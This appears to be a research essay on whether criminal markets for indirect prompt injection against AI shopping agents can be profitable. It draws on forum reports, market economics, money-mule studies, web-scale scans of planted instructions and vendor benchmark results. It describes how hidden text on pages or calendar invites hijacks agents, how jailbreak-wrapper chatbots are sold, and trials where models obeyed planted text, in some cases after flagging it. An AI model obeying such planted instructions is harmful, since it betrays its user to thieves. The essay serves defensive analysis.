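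This fills part of the gap in the forum research by Hughes and colleagues, who saw no practical discussion of such attacks up to July 2026 but could read only open forums, which anyone can join. The two findings are compatible, because a new criminal product may well appear first among vetted people and reach the open forums later if it works.

Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says it had not seen anyone use them regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers say it is debatable whether the text planted in one sample document would make an agent act as the seller intended. In August, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had still found no specific attacks using these tools and described the activity as exploration and testing.

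The calendar tool fits the argument that attackers don't have to fool anyone. Phishing gangs already sent calendar invitations containing links to fake login pages, but the recipient had to click. An agent that summarises its user's calendar may read the invitation without the user doing anything. Proofpoint expects more criminals to try such attacks as AI applications become more common, but thinks most have little reason to change while deceiving people works so well. It sells protection against these threats, which gives it some incentive to stress them, so its admission that it had seen no large-scale use is probably more reliable than its expectation that such use may be "just around the corner".

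The price is low, equal to that of the cheapest exploit in the Russian market that Allodi studied. Blackhole cost about $230 a month even on the three-month licence. A low price could mean that sellers want to attract customers to a new product or that they know the tools don't do much, and an advertisement isn't enough to tell which.

### Cheating among criminals

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) asked why a criminal would sell a stolen card number for 50 cents if it gave access to $2,000. They looked at the chat channels where criminals then advertised cards, phishing kits and other goods, and concluded that many of the sellers were cheating. Criminals call such sellers "rippers" because they take the money and deliver nothing, or something worthless.

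The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how this kind of uncertainty can ruin a market. Suppose that tools are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to their sellers, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyer and seller could then both profit from a trade at any level of quality, but only the seller knows which tools are good. If the going price is $80, nobody with a tool worth more than $80 to them will sell, so the tools on offer are worth an average of $40 to their sellers and $60 to buyers, and no sensible buyer will pay $80. At a lower price, more of the sellers with good tools leave, and the average tool is again worth less to buyers than the price. In the simple version of the model, no one trades at all.

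Herley and Florêncio describe the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every purchase, and give a worked example using stolen cards. A good card yields $35 of fraud after the banks have blocked most attempts, and cards sell for $3.50. If buyers want to double their money, and $q$ is the share of cards that come from rippers, then

$$35 \times (1 - q) - 3.50 = 3.50$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. In other words, the low price makes sense if four cards out of five are worthless. Of every $3,500 that buyers spend, rippers take $2,800 and honest thieves get $700. These are illustrative numbers rather than measurements, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had documented a single completed sale.

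Software is an especially risky purchase on these markets. Researchers found that some phishing kits sold there contained hidden code that sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author as well as to the customer. The customer found the victims but then had to compete with the author for access to their accounts. A dishonest author could cheat buyers of injection tools in a similar way, and those buyers would be no better able to inspect the software.

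Herley and Florêncio concluded that the underground economy has two tiers. Organised gangs deal repeatedly with partners they trust and keep most of the profit. The rest trade with strangers because they are new, have no partners or have something they can't turn into money themselves. By this reasoning, the owner of a highly profitable injection tool would use it or share it with a few associates rather than advertise it for $150.

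This doesn't quite follow, because a toolmaker may be good at programming but have no way to move stolen money, or may prefer a steady income from fees to the risks of robbing people. The makers of successful exploit kits presumably rented them out for such reasons, and their customers infected a great many computers. The chat channels of 2009 were also unusually bad places to shop, because anyone could join and a seller accused of cheating could come back under another name. On the forums that Thomas and colleagues describe, trusted members test new products before others buy them, and some forums interview applicants and ask for references. Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) found that successful criminal forum markets resemble one another more than they resemble other forum markets, which suggests that certain features help trade to work. Cheating makes a market in injection tools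 harder to sustain, but the earlier kits show that criminals can sometimes manage it.

Rental also limits the buyer's risk. A customer who pays $150 for one month and gets nothing can stop paying, and a seller who wants the next payment has a reason to keep the tool working. A single large sale offers neither protection, because an anonymous seller can disappear afterward.

Herley and Florêncio's more lasting warning is that busy sellers aren't evidence that their customers make money. They compare the underground markets to the Klondike gold rush of the late 1890s, when more than 100,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 found any gold. Seattle merchants still sold the prospectors over $25 million worth of goods, about half the value of all the gold found. Herley and Florêncio also argue that security companies accidentally recruit criminals when they repeat exaggerated stories of easy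 money. A report that injection tools are on sale could similarly bring customers to sellers whose tools have never worked.

### The WormGPT copycats

WormGPT was a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023 as an AI model without restrictions. Its creator closed it that August, after it attracted attention from the press and the police. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), later products called WormGPT share no code with the original. Many are simple programs that pass the customer's questions to an ordinary commercial model, along with instructions meant to get around its restrictions. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* records subscriptions to one copycat at $15 or $50 a month.

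The market for these products looks quite professional, with monthly plans, private support channels and premium versions. But Rapid7 found that many of the services were short-lived or deceptive, and some were just public models at inflated prices. A few did provide useful help, and Rapid7 thinks the demand is real. New services keep appearing. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* reported in September 2026 that the security company Sophos had found another uncensored AI service on sale by subscription.

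The precedent supports part of the case for a service market, because it shows that criminals will pay for AI tools by the month and that sellers will keep supplying them for years. It gives much less support to the idea that customers earn money with them. Buyers of an injection tool might also take longer to recognise a bad purchase. The customer of a criminal chatbot can see at once whether it refuses a request, but when planted text brings in no money, the tool may be at fault or the right agents may never have read the text.

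The copycats also depend on the companies whose models they use. One forum user quoted by ReliaQuest complained that the "censorship gets stronger and stronger with each update". ReliaQuest found that many criminals were moving to models they could download and run themselves, which are often less capable but don't change without warning. Others buy access to accounts with fewer restrictions. These options can help a criminal who wants a model to write phishing emails, but they don't help with injection in the same way, because the injected instructions have to work on the model used by the victim's agent, and the victim's supplier decides when to update it.

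### What an update does to a purchased tool

How long a criminal tool keeps working affects its value, and Thomas and colleagues treat this as one of the main things to measure. A solved sign-up puzzle works once. A stolen account works until its owner takes it back. An exploit kit works until every potential victim has installed the updates that fix the flaws it exploits, which can take years because so many people delay them. In the market Allodi studied, the average exploit went on sale about 18 months after the flaw became public, and still found buyers.

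Consumer agents are different because, as noted earlier, the company can update every user's agent at once. A toolmaker can't rely on millions of people still using last year's version. (Businesses that run their own agents may update more slowly.)

If each new injection costs $10,000 to develop, a toolmaker who needs one a month must have 67 customers paying $150 each to break even. If updates or new filters break the tool every week, the cost rises to about $40,000 a month and the toolmaker needs 267 customers. With the 100 customers in the earlier example, a monthly profit of $5,000 becomes a loss of $25,000. Later injections might cost less to find than the first, which would make the loss smaller.

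The customer has a similar problem. Suppose a working tool earns its user $1,000 a month before the $150 fee, and a buyer who doesn't trust strangers wants an expected income of twice the fee, or $300. Buying then makes sense even if 70% of sellers are cheats. If the tool stops working after a week and the seller doesn't repair it, it earns only about $230, and buying is a poor choice even when every seller is honest. A short life therefore does more damage in a market where people also cheat, because the same earnings have to cover both risks.

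*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes experiments that give some evidence of how well ready-made attacks work after a model is changed. University researchers from KTH in Sweden, Waterloo in Canada and Zhejiang in China retrained small models to resist injection and to check whether each action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against each of the two small models tested this way. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because an unprotected model failed them.

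The same researchers examined two published tools that generate attacks automatically. One produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282, but many of these seemed to be the same few tricks in different words. If criminals sold a generator with the same weakness, it could produce thousands of texts and one good defensive update could still block most of them.

An update doesn't always stop unfamiliar attacks, though. When the researchers retrained a model on the larger collection, such attacks still hijacked it in up to 19 of the 40 difficult tasks, compared with up to 11 for the smaller collection. This was a small test on small models, so the results aren't forecasts for Muse or Dots. It suggests that a fixed collection of injections would lose value quickly after a good update, while a service that kept finding new ones might last longer. Subscribers to such a service would be paying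 mainly for the new injections.

Maintenance can make a criminal tool too expensive to compete. Criminals once bought software to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to stop automated sign-ups. One seller advertised programs that solved roughly 25% to 50% of them, but websites kept changing the puzzles, and maintaining the software came to cost more than paying people to solve them. Workers in low-wage countries solved 1,000 puzzles for as little as $1 with over 98% accuracy, so criminals who wanted fake accounts hired them instead. Injection tools would face similar competition from ordinary phishing kits, which don't stop working when an AI company updates its model.

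### What would settle the question

OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a summary of research by X-Labs, mentions ten planted instructions on live websites. It also reports shared templates across several sites, which it presents as a hint of organised activity. A common tool would produce shared templates, but so would one person with several websites or several people copying from the same blog post, so the templates don't show that anyone bought a tool.

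Renewals would be much better evidence. A curious beginner might pay $150 once, but a fraudster who pays for a sixth month has probably earned more than the fees. The most informative renewals would come just after an agent company's update, when customers decide whether they trust the seller to repair the tool. Outsiders could learn about renewals if a seller's records leaked, as has happened with other criminal services. The leaked records of one business that rented out attacks to knock websites offline showed more than 300 customers and 48,000 attacks.

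Resale is harder to interpret. People who resell access to a tool they didn't make probably expect demand for it, and a market in discounted copies would suggest that the original had a reputation worth exploiting. But resellers have used the WormGPT name for three years without the original product. Investigators would need to check that the resold tool was the same as the original and that it still worked.

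Customer support is similarly hard to interpret, because the copycats advertise it too. Customers' requests would be better evidence of whether a tool works than the existence of a support channel. People using a tool to steal report specific failures, such as an agent that has stopped complying, and ask when the tool will be fixed, while people who have bought a worthless tool mostly ask for refunds.

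The clearest evidence that injection tools are sold like phishing kits would be a tool recovered from a real fraud case, along with records of what it stole and from whom. Gambit found its evidence of AI-assisted card theft on the operator's server, and a similar find could show whether the operator had rented the injection tool or written it. One case would show that buying or renting such a tool can be profitable, and finding the same tool in several unrelated cases, across more than one model update, would show that a market exists.

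## The view that moving the money is the real limit

A criminal with a working injection tool, rented or home-made, still has to turn control of an agent into money they can spend. Some researchers think most of the difficulty in online crime lies in this step. Criminals already have more stolen passwords and cards than they can use, so on this view another way into people's accounts adds little to their income. The Gambit case is consistent with this view, since nobody has shown that the operator made any money from the stolen cards.

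### Why a stolen password is not stolen money

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that banks must be able to reverse most transfers made with a stolen password or find out who received the money, because otherwise they could not afford to offer refunds. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks promise to refund the full loss. If a password were enough to send money away irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send her savings to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect the refund.

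Some payments, such as Western Union transfers, were irreversible, but the sender had to turn up in person, show identification and sign, so a thief with only a password needed a mule to send one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has then lost nothing, and the mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief gained. The thief has really stolen from the mule, using a temporary balance from the victim's account to make the job look genuine. If the mule's account is empty, one of the banks absorbs the loss.

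Mules are also harder to get than passwords. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. Researchers who examined one network of infected computers found that it collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of roughly 300,000 a year. If each mule handled one transfer, the network's owners would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password. The network equipment company Cisco estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mule capacity by 10,000 to one.

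Prices also suggested that moving the money was the real limit. Sellers offered bank credentials for at most 5% of the account balance, which left at least 95% for whoever could empty the account. Some of that discount may instead have come from the cheating that the same two researchers had described in 2009.

Florêncio and Herley's argument covers only the bank accounts of American consumers. The blogger jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, repeats Krebs's objection that the main victims of stolen banking credentials were small and mid-size businesses, which had to bear the losses themselves. Florêncio and Herley accept that businesses make better targets, but banks often reversed those transfers too. In the five business thefts they list from Krebs's reporting, banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of the $5 million taken, though cases that reach a journalist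 may not be typical.

### A limit on the number of thefts

The equation for an attack's value, given earlier, treats cash-out as a percentage: the criminal keeps a share $k$ of each theft. A shortage of mules works differently, because it limits how many thefts a gang can finish. If $M$ is the number its mules can handle, the equation becomes

$$V = \min(N \times s,\; M) \times g \times k - C$$

Suppose 10,000 agents read a payload containing instructions to make a payment, and one in a hundred complies. That gives 100 successes, but a gang with 20 mules who can each receive one transfer can collect only 20 of the payments. If agents became ten times easier to fool, the gang would have 1,000 successes and still collect only 20. Better defences would also make no difference at first. If an agent company halved the success rate to one in 200, the gang would still have 50 successes. The rate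 would have to fall below one in 500 before the gang lost any transfers.

Florêncio and Herley compare stolen passwords to a large lake drained by a narrow pipe, because thieves can get into more accounts than they can move money out of. Preventing some of the thefts might therefore not reduce the harm at all. This slightly overstates the case, since a gang that gets into 1,000 accounts can pick the 20 richest and earn more from each than a gang with fewer to choose from.

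### Three banks behind most spam sales

The best measurements of a payment bottleneck come from the spam trade. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam from the email to the parcel. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses that spammers had advertised. They visited the sites and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software into 45 sales programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, using prepaid cards from a cooperating company that could tell them which bank received each payment. Of these purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 settled.

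Only 13 banks appeared in the data. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each programme. This figure rests on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its websites, which was true in all but two instances.

Levchenko and colleagues also compared how hard each part of the business was to replace. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies would host a website. But a seller needed a merchant account to accept cards, which took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. The researchers kept ordering for four more months and found that many programmes stayed with their banks. Those that moved mostly went to banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

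Spammers' customers wanted the goods, which is an advantage a thief would lack. If a criminal set up a shop and used injection to make agents buy from it, the shop would need a merchant account too. It would have to keep that account while people who never wanted the goods disputed the charges.

### When payment accounts closed

The 2011 study could only predict that closing merchant accounts would hurt sellers. Several of the same researchers were soon able to check this in *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). Over two years, they placed 429 successful orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes, and the payments went to 30 banks. In November 2011, brand owners began sending the card networks complaints about particular merchant accounts. Most of those accounts disappeared within 30 days. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three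 to six months, and a seller whose account closed could lose that money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

The researchers looked at what happened to the next purchase from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

| Next purchase | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
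| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Counterfeit software sellers did badly. One large software company pursued all of them and complained again whenever they opened new accounts. One forum user wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later someone posted that every programme had closed. Two sellers, however, kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products.

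Pharmacies mostly survived. Complaints drove them to other banks, but their sales stopped no more often than when nobody had complained. They lied to banks about what they sold, and some demanded identity documents from new customers to keep undercover buyers out. Adapting was expensive, and one person who advertised for such a pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Closing payment accounts therefore worked best when somebody did it relentlessly, and against a trade with less money to spend on getting around it.

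Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead, without success. Their failure is weak evidence about the present, because they needed ordinary shoppers to pay in an unfamiliar currency, whereas someone robbing a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't.

Pressure on payments can also reach people who sell criminal tools, since anyone renting out injection tools at $150 a month needs a way to collect the money. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee and found that undermining their payment channels limited what they could do and made accepting money riskier.

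### The Fraudster's Trilemma

In 2026, two researchers at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments platform, generalised this pattern into what they call the Fraudster's Trilemma. They argue that organised attackers cannot combine large scale, low cost and dispersed cash-out. Software can run thousands of fake accounts cheaply, but each place where the money comes out needs a willing merchant, driver or account holder. If a gang uses only a few of these people, its takings stand out because they all go to the same places. Recruiting hundreds costs too much, and a gang that stays small enough to avoid the problem earns little.

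If that is right, a company can find fraud by looking at who receives the money, even when it can't recognise the attack. The Grab researchers take some weak sign of fraud, count how often it occurs among the payments to each recipient, and compare the result with the normal rate. Let $h$ be the number of payments with the sign, $t$ the recipient's total number of payments, $p$ the normal rate and $a$ the average number of payments per recipient. The score is

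$$z = \frac{\tilde{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}}, \qquad \tilde{p} = \frac{h + a\,p}{t + a}$$

The second formula pulls recipients with few payments back toward the normal rate. Say passengers use a promotion on 5% of trips and the average driver makes 100 trips. A driver with promotions on 60 of 100 trips scores about 12.6. A driver with two trips, both on promotions, scores about 0.1, because two trips could easily be a coincidence.

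They tested the method on a real case from the second half of 2025. A group had opened thousands of fake passenger accounts and used promotional codes to cover most or all of the cost of trips with colluding drivers. The company paid the drivers, so no customer lost money. Using a promotion is very weak evidence of fraud, since only about 16% of the accounts that used one on a day at the height of the scheme were fraudulent. When the researchers kept only accounts linked to drivers who scored 10 or more, 3,322 of the remaining 3,650 (91%) were known to be fraudulent. The filter missed only 15 of the known fraudsters.

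The second test used a case of stolen cards, in which the money left through fewer than ten merchants. The sign this time was a suspicious device. Of the 466 users flagged on one day, only 81 were on the police's list, but the list was incomplete. The researchers later checked 20 of the others and found that the company had since closed all 20 accounts. They estimate that at least 87% of the flagged users were fraudulent. But nearly half of the known fraudsters didn't show the sign, and the method can't find people without it.

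Employees of the platform ran both tests, using data that outsiders can't examine. The formula may also matter less than the grouping, because simply counting suspicious payments picked out the same recipients at the strictest threshold. The promotion scheme ran for months despite being so concentrated, and it began to shrink when the company paused some promotions in late November, several weeks before the detector went live. The evidence that cash-out is concentrated is stronger than the evidence that spotting the concentration stops a gang.

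### Are mules still scarce?

Florêncio and Herley wrote when banks often had time to reverse a transfer. Instant payments have reduced that time. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts in the summer of 2024 at Lloyds, a British bank that supplied the data and paid for the research. Nearly 28% of the money that came into the accounts left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, uses a delay from a central bank case in which money typically left the first account after three minutes.

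Mules no longer look scarce in absolute numbers either. According to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026), an Indian government registry has sent banks details of more than two million accounts that received money directly from victims. Criminals can clearly recruit on a large scale, but they must also keep replacing accounts, because the authorities have already identified these ones.

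The receiving account is still a useful place to look for fraud. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a mule-detection system in live use with a yield of 89%, compared with 61% for the rules it replaced. Yield presumably means the share of alerts that prove correct, so it doesn't measure how many mules the system misses. At Lloyds, 38% of the money that mules sent on by instant payment went to three digital firms. Westmore and Owen also found that nearly a fifth of all the money left the mule accounts by debit card, often for food, drink and taxis. Mules probably spent some of that on themselves, so it would never have reached the organisers.

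The shortage that Florêncio and Herley described has therefore eased since 2011. Cash-out still costs criminals money and exposes them to anyone watching the receiving accounts, but it seems less like a fixed limit on how many thefts they can complete.

### Applying the argument to agents

If an injected agent sends money from its user's bank account, the thief needs a money mule, just as someone who had stolen the password would. If the agent buys goods with a saved card, someone has to receive and resell them before the user disputes the charge.

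The companies involved may also be well placed to notice such thefts. One company's payment processor sees purchases by millions of agents, so hundreds of agents suddenly paying the same unfamiliar shop could stand out, as the Grab drivers did, even if nobody knew which payload had fooled them. This is an inference from ride-hailing, and small thefts spread over many shops would be harder to see.

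A bigger difficulty is that Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on the customer being able to say truthfully that somebody else made the transfer. A customer who uses an agent has given it access to the account and may even have approved the payment at a confirmation step. The closest existing crime is authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. British victims lost over £450 million to it in 2024, much of it through mule accounts. Since then, British rules have required firms to reimburse many victims, but a refund doesn't take the money back from the criminal. Fraud on this scale is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view, that cash-out is so scarce that better access hardly matters.

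Injection might also help criminals cash out. An agent's fraudulent payment arrives through the same service as the user's real purchases, so a bank has less reason to suspect that a stranger made it. If banks blocked fewer payments, the criminal's share $k$ would rise along with the number of successes. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

### Where injection crime should appear

The Grab researchers concede that loosely controlled cryptocurrency exits and automated resale of digital goods weaken their trilemma, because both make it cheaper to spread the cash-out. Neither removes the problem entirely. *Tracing the Shadows* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency laundering, describes thieves moving stolen funds through many transfers and eventually gathering them at exit services. The most notable are centralised exchanges, whose identity checks can help investigators freeze the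 money. The study doesn't follow funds that go through mixers, services that hide where money came from, so it can't measure how much escapes that way.

Other attacks earn money without accessing the victim's account. A shop that tricks agents into ranking its products higher gets paid by customers who think they made an ordinary purchase. It needs a merchant account like any other shop, but it should face far fewer disputed charges than a thief would.

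If moving money is the real limit, injection crime should concentrate where payments are irreversible, as in thefts from cryptocurrency wallets, or where the criminal doesn't have to take a payment from the victim. Card purchases and bank transfers should remain a small share of it, even if agents are easy to fool. A series of injection thefts through ordinary bank accounts, with the thieves keeping most of the money, would be strong evidence against this view. A lack of such thefts would support it only if agents still followed planted instructions often enough to make them possible.

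## How common the attacks are and how often they succeed

All three views depend on how often agents encounter planted instructions and how often they follow them. Researchers have measured both, but usually in separate studies and rarely on the consumer agents that have access to people's payment cards.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. (The OffSeq summary mentioned earlier has the same title but covers different research.) They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

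Their software searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted them, grouping similar pages and reading the doubtful ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as real instructions to a model. These appeared on 9,676 pages across only 285 hosts.

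The researchers added material from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These extra searches looked directly for the known phrases, so they help show what planted instructions are like but not how common they are. Only the Common Crawl figures are suitable for estimating that, and they put planted instructions on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

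In the Common Crawl data, website operators had written 81% of these instructions. Another 18% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments. Operators of ordinary websites seldom want to steal from their own visitors, which suggests that theft isn't the usual motive.

The texts were also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all cases. One template appeared 541 times, always on the same host, so high counts can come from very few decisions. Shared templates aren't proof that anyone bought a tool.

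Many of the instructions are fairly old. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year before already contained an instruction. Those instructions were in place by the autumn of 2024, about two years before Muse and Dots existed, so the people who wrote them can hardly have had today's shopping agents in mind.

### What the instructions are for

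Khodayari and colleagues worked out the aims by reading groups of similar instructions. One instruction can have several aims, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing which visitors are bots | 3,096 | 245 |
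| Overriding the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The main conflict here is between people who publish on the web and companies that collect their work automatically. A blogger who doesn't want her posts used as training data might plant a line meant to spoil the output of any model that reads them. The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but they found that both mostly target programs that gather web pages in bulk. Some of the "attackers" in the first row probably see themselves as defending their work.

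The table has no row for payments because the researchers found no such category. Of the 13 instructions aimed at stealing data, nine were meant to make a model reveal its developer's private instructions, and the other four were meant to obtain secrets such as access keys. So at most four of the 15,387 instructions were aimed at something a thief could readily sell.

Promotion made up about a tenth of the total, far more than theft. This fits the view that moving the money is the real limit on theft, since a seller who gets a better recommendation doesn't need a money mule. A simpler explanation is that promotion works on any model that summarises or recommends, and such models were in wide use long before agents could pay for things.

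By a rough calculation, these numbers imply little theft. Suppose 2.5 million agents, about the number of people who use Muse every day, each read 100 randomly chosen pages a day. With instructions planted on one page in 124,000, they would meet about 2,000 a day. At the 3.9% average success rate for plain text in the trials described below, they would obey about 80 of these, nearly all of them requests for nonsense, copyright notices and the like. Across all 2.5 million agents, one would obey one of the four requests for secrets about once every seven weeks. Neither real agents nor thieves choose pages at random, so this estimate describes the web as it was in late 2025, not what a determined criminal could do with it.

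### 5,200 trials with real planted text

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read all the answers and counted an attack as successful when the model followed the planted text instead of summarising the page.

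| What the model received | Followed the planted text | Failed because of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with all page structure removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured description of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The full response from the web server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The planted text succeeded in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%) across all formats and models. The highest rate was for the three smallest models on plain text, which complied in 24 of 300 trials (8%). The larger groups of models complied 2.4% to 3.4% of the time on the same plain text.

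Keeping the page's structure helped because the structure contains clues that a passage isn't part of the normal page. About 87% of the instructions were in places where visitors to the site wouldn't see them. Converting the page to plain text removes the distinction between visible and hidden text, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

The errors make the lower figures look better than they are. Long inputs caused some models to produce nothing usable, and those trials counted as unsuccessful attacks. Leaving those trials out raises the success rate for the page's code from 1.1% to 1.4%, and for the full server response from 0.2% to 0.3%. Both are still well below the plain-text rate, so the structure seems to account for most of the improvement.

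Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. In six trials the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates can't simply stand in for $s$, the success rate of a theft, in the break-even calculation. The models in the trials had no card, mailbox or any other tool. A model that switches to nonsense halfway through a summary might still refuse to send $200 to a stranger, and a model that writes a good summary might go wrong during a long shopping task. Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks could be more or less vulnerable. Most of the planted texts were also crude, written by people who had probably never tested them. The 1.6% therefore measures how well ordinary website owners distract a model, and a professional thief would presumably do better. The only closed commercial models in the trials were GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since surpassed, and a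 small model from ByteDance.

### Google's 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, its own scan of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched several monthly editions, each with two to three billion pages. They looked for common phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text seemed out of place, and then checked the results by hand. As in the other study, most of the first matches were harmless because many people write about prompt injection.

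The confirmed cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, guidance on how to summarise a page and attempts to get a business recommended. Google classed data theft and commands to delete the files on a user's machine as malicious. It found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. Many of the deletion commands also looked like pranks or experiments. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that security experts had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet applied that research on a large scale.

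Google reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, the finding that attracted most attention, but gave no starting number. A 32% rise would take the 13 data-theft instructions in the Khodayari study to 17, or 25,000 cases to 33,000, and those increases would call for very different responses.

Small numbers can also rise for trivial reasons. One operator who adds a line to every page of a large site can create hundreds of new cases in an afternoon, as the template with 541 copies on one host shows. A count of hosts would be less sensitive to this, but Google didn't publish one. The 32% also seems to leave out promotion, the kind of injection with the clearest commercial motive, because Google doesn't appear to classify it as malicious.

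Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper to run. The forecast may well be right, but a three-month rise from an unknown base is weak evidence for it.

### What a web archive can't contain

Both studies searched for known phrases, so they would miss instructions in unusual wording and probably most of those in languages other than English. Neither looked for instructions inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound on explicit text instructions. Their search would catch careless pranks more easily than careful attempts at theft, so the very low share of theft could partly reflect this difference.

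The larger gap is that Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid crawling, including most social media, which Google plans to study separately. It also contains no one's email or calendar. Of the four kinds of tool that Proofpoint saw advertised on criminal forums, only one generates web pages, so criminals could use the other three for months without leaving a trace in a web archive.

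Security companies have published examples that such searches might miss. Khodayari and colleagues cite a report by Palo Alto Networks, which found disguised injections in its own internet traffic data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes cases from live websites that Forcepoint published in the same week as Google. These examples show that more serious attempts exist, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the companies don't say how many pages they examined.

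### Tests on current agents

AI companies and their contractors have tested models against much better attacks. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. A system card is the testing report a company issues with a new model. Anthropic has an interest in good results, although an outside security company, Gray Swan, ran several of the tests. The figures are also one release old, since Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

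Gray Swan builds its benchmark from public competitions in which people try to mislead AI agents. It worked with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and with AI companies. The edition used in September had 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. Gray Swan kept 1,804 competition entries that had worked on many different models.

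| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Other companies' models did worse. Attacks on the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and for most of the rest the rate was between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against injection and the others through their public services, which may have had some. If this skewed the results, it favoured Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their entries to those models.

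A score depends on the version of the test as well as on the model. Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, when the model scored 4.8%, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and some test settings had changed.

OpenAI has published less data for such a table. VentureBeat compared the companies' system cards in February 2026 and found no equivalent figures in OpenAI's. Two months earlier, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

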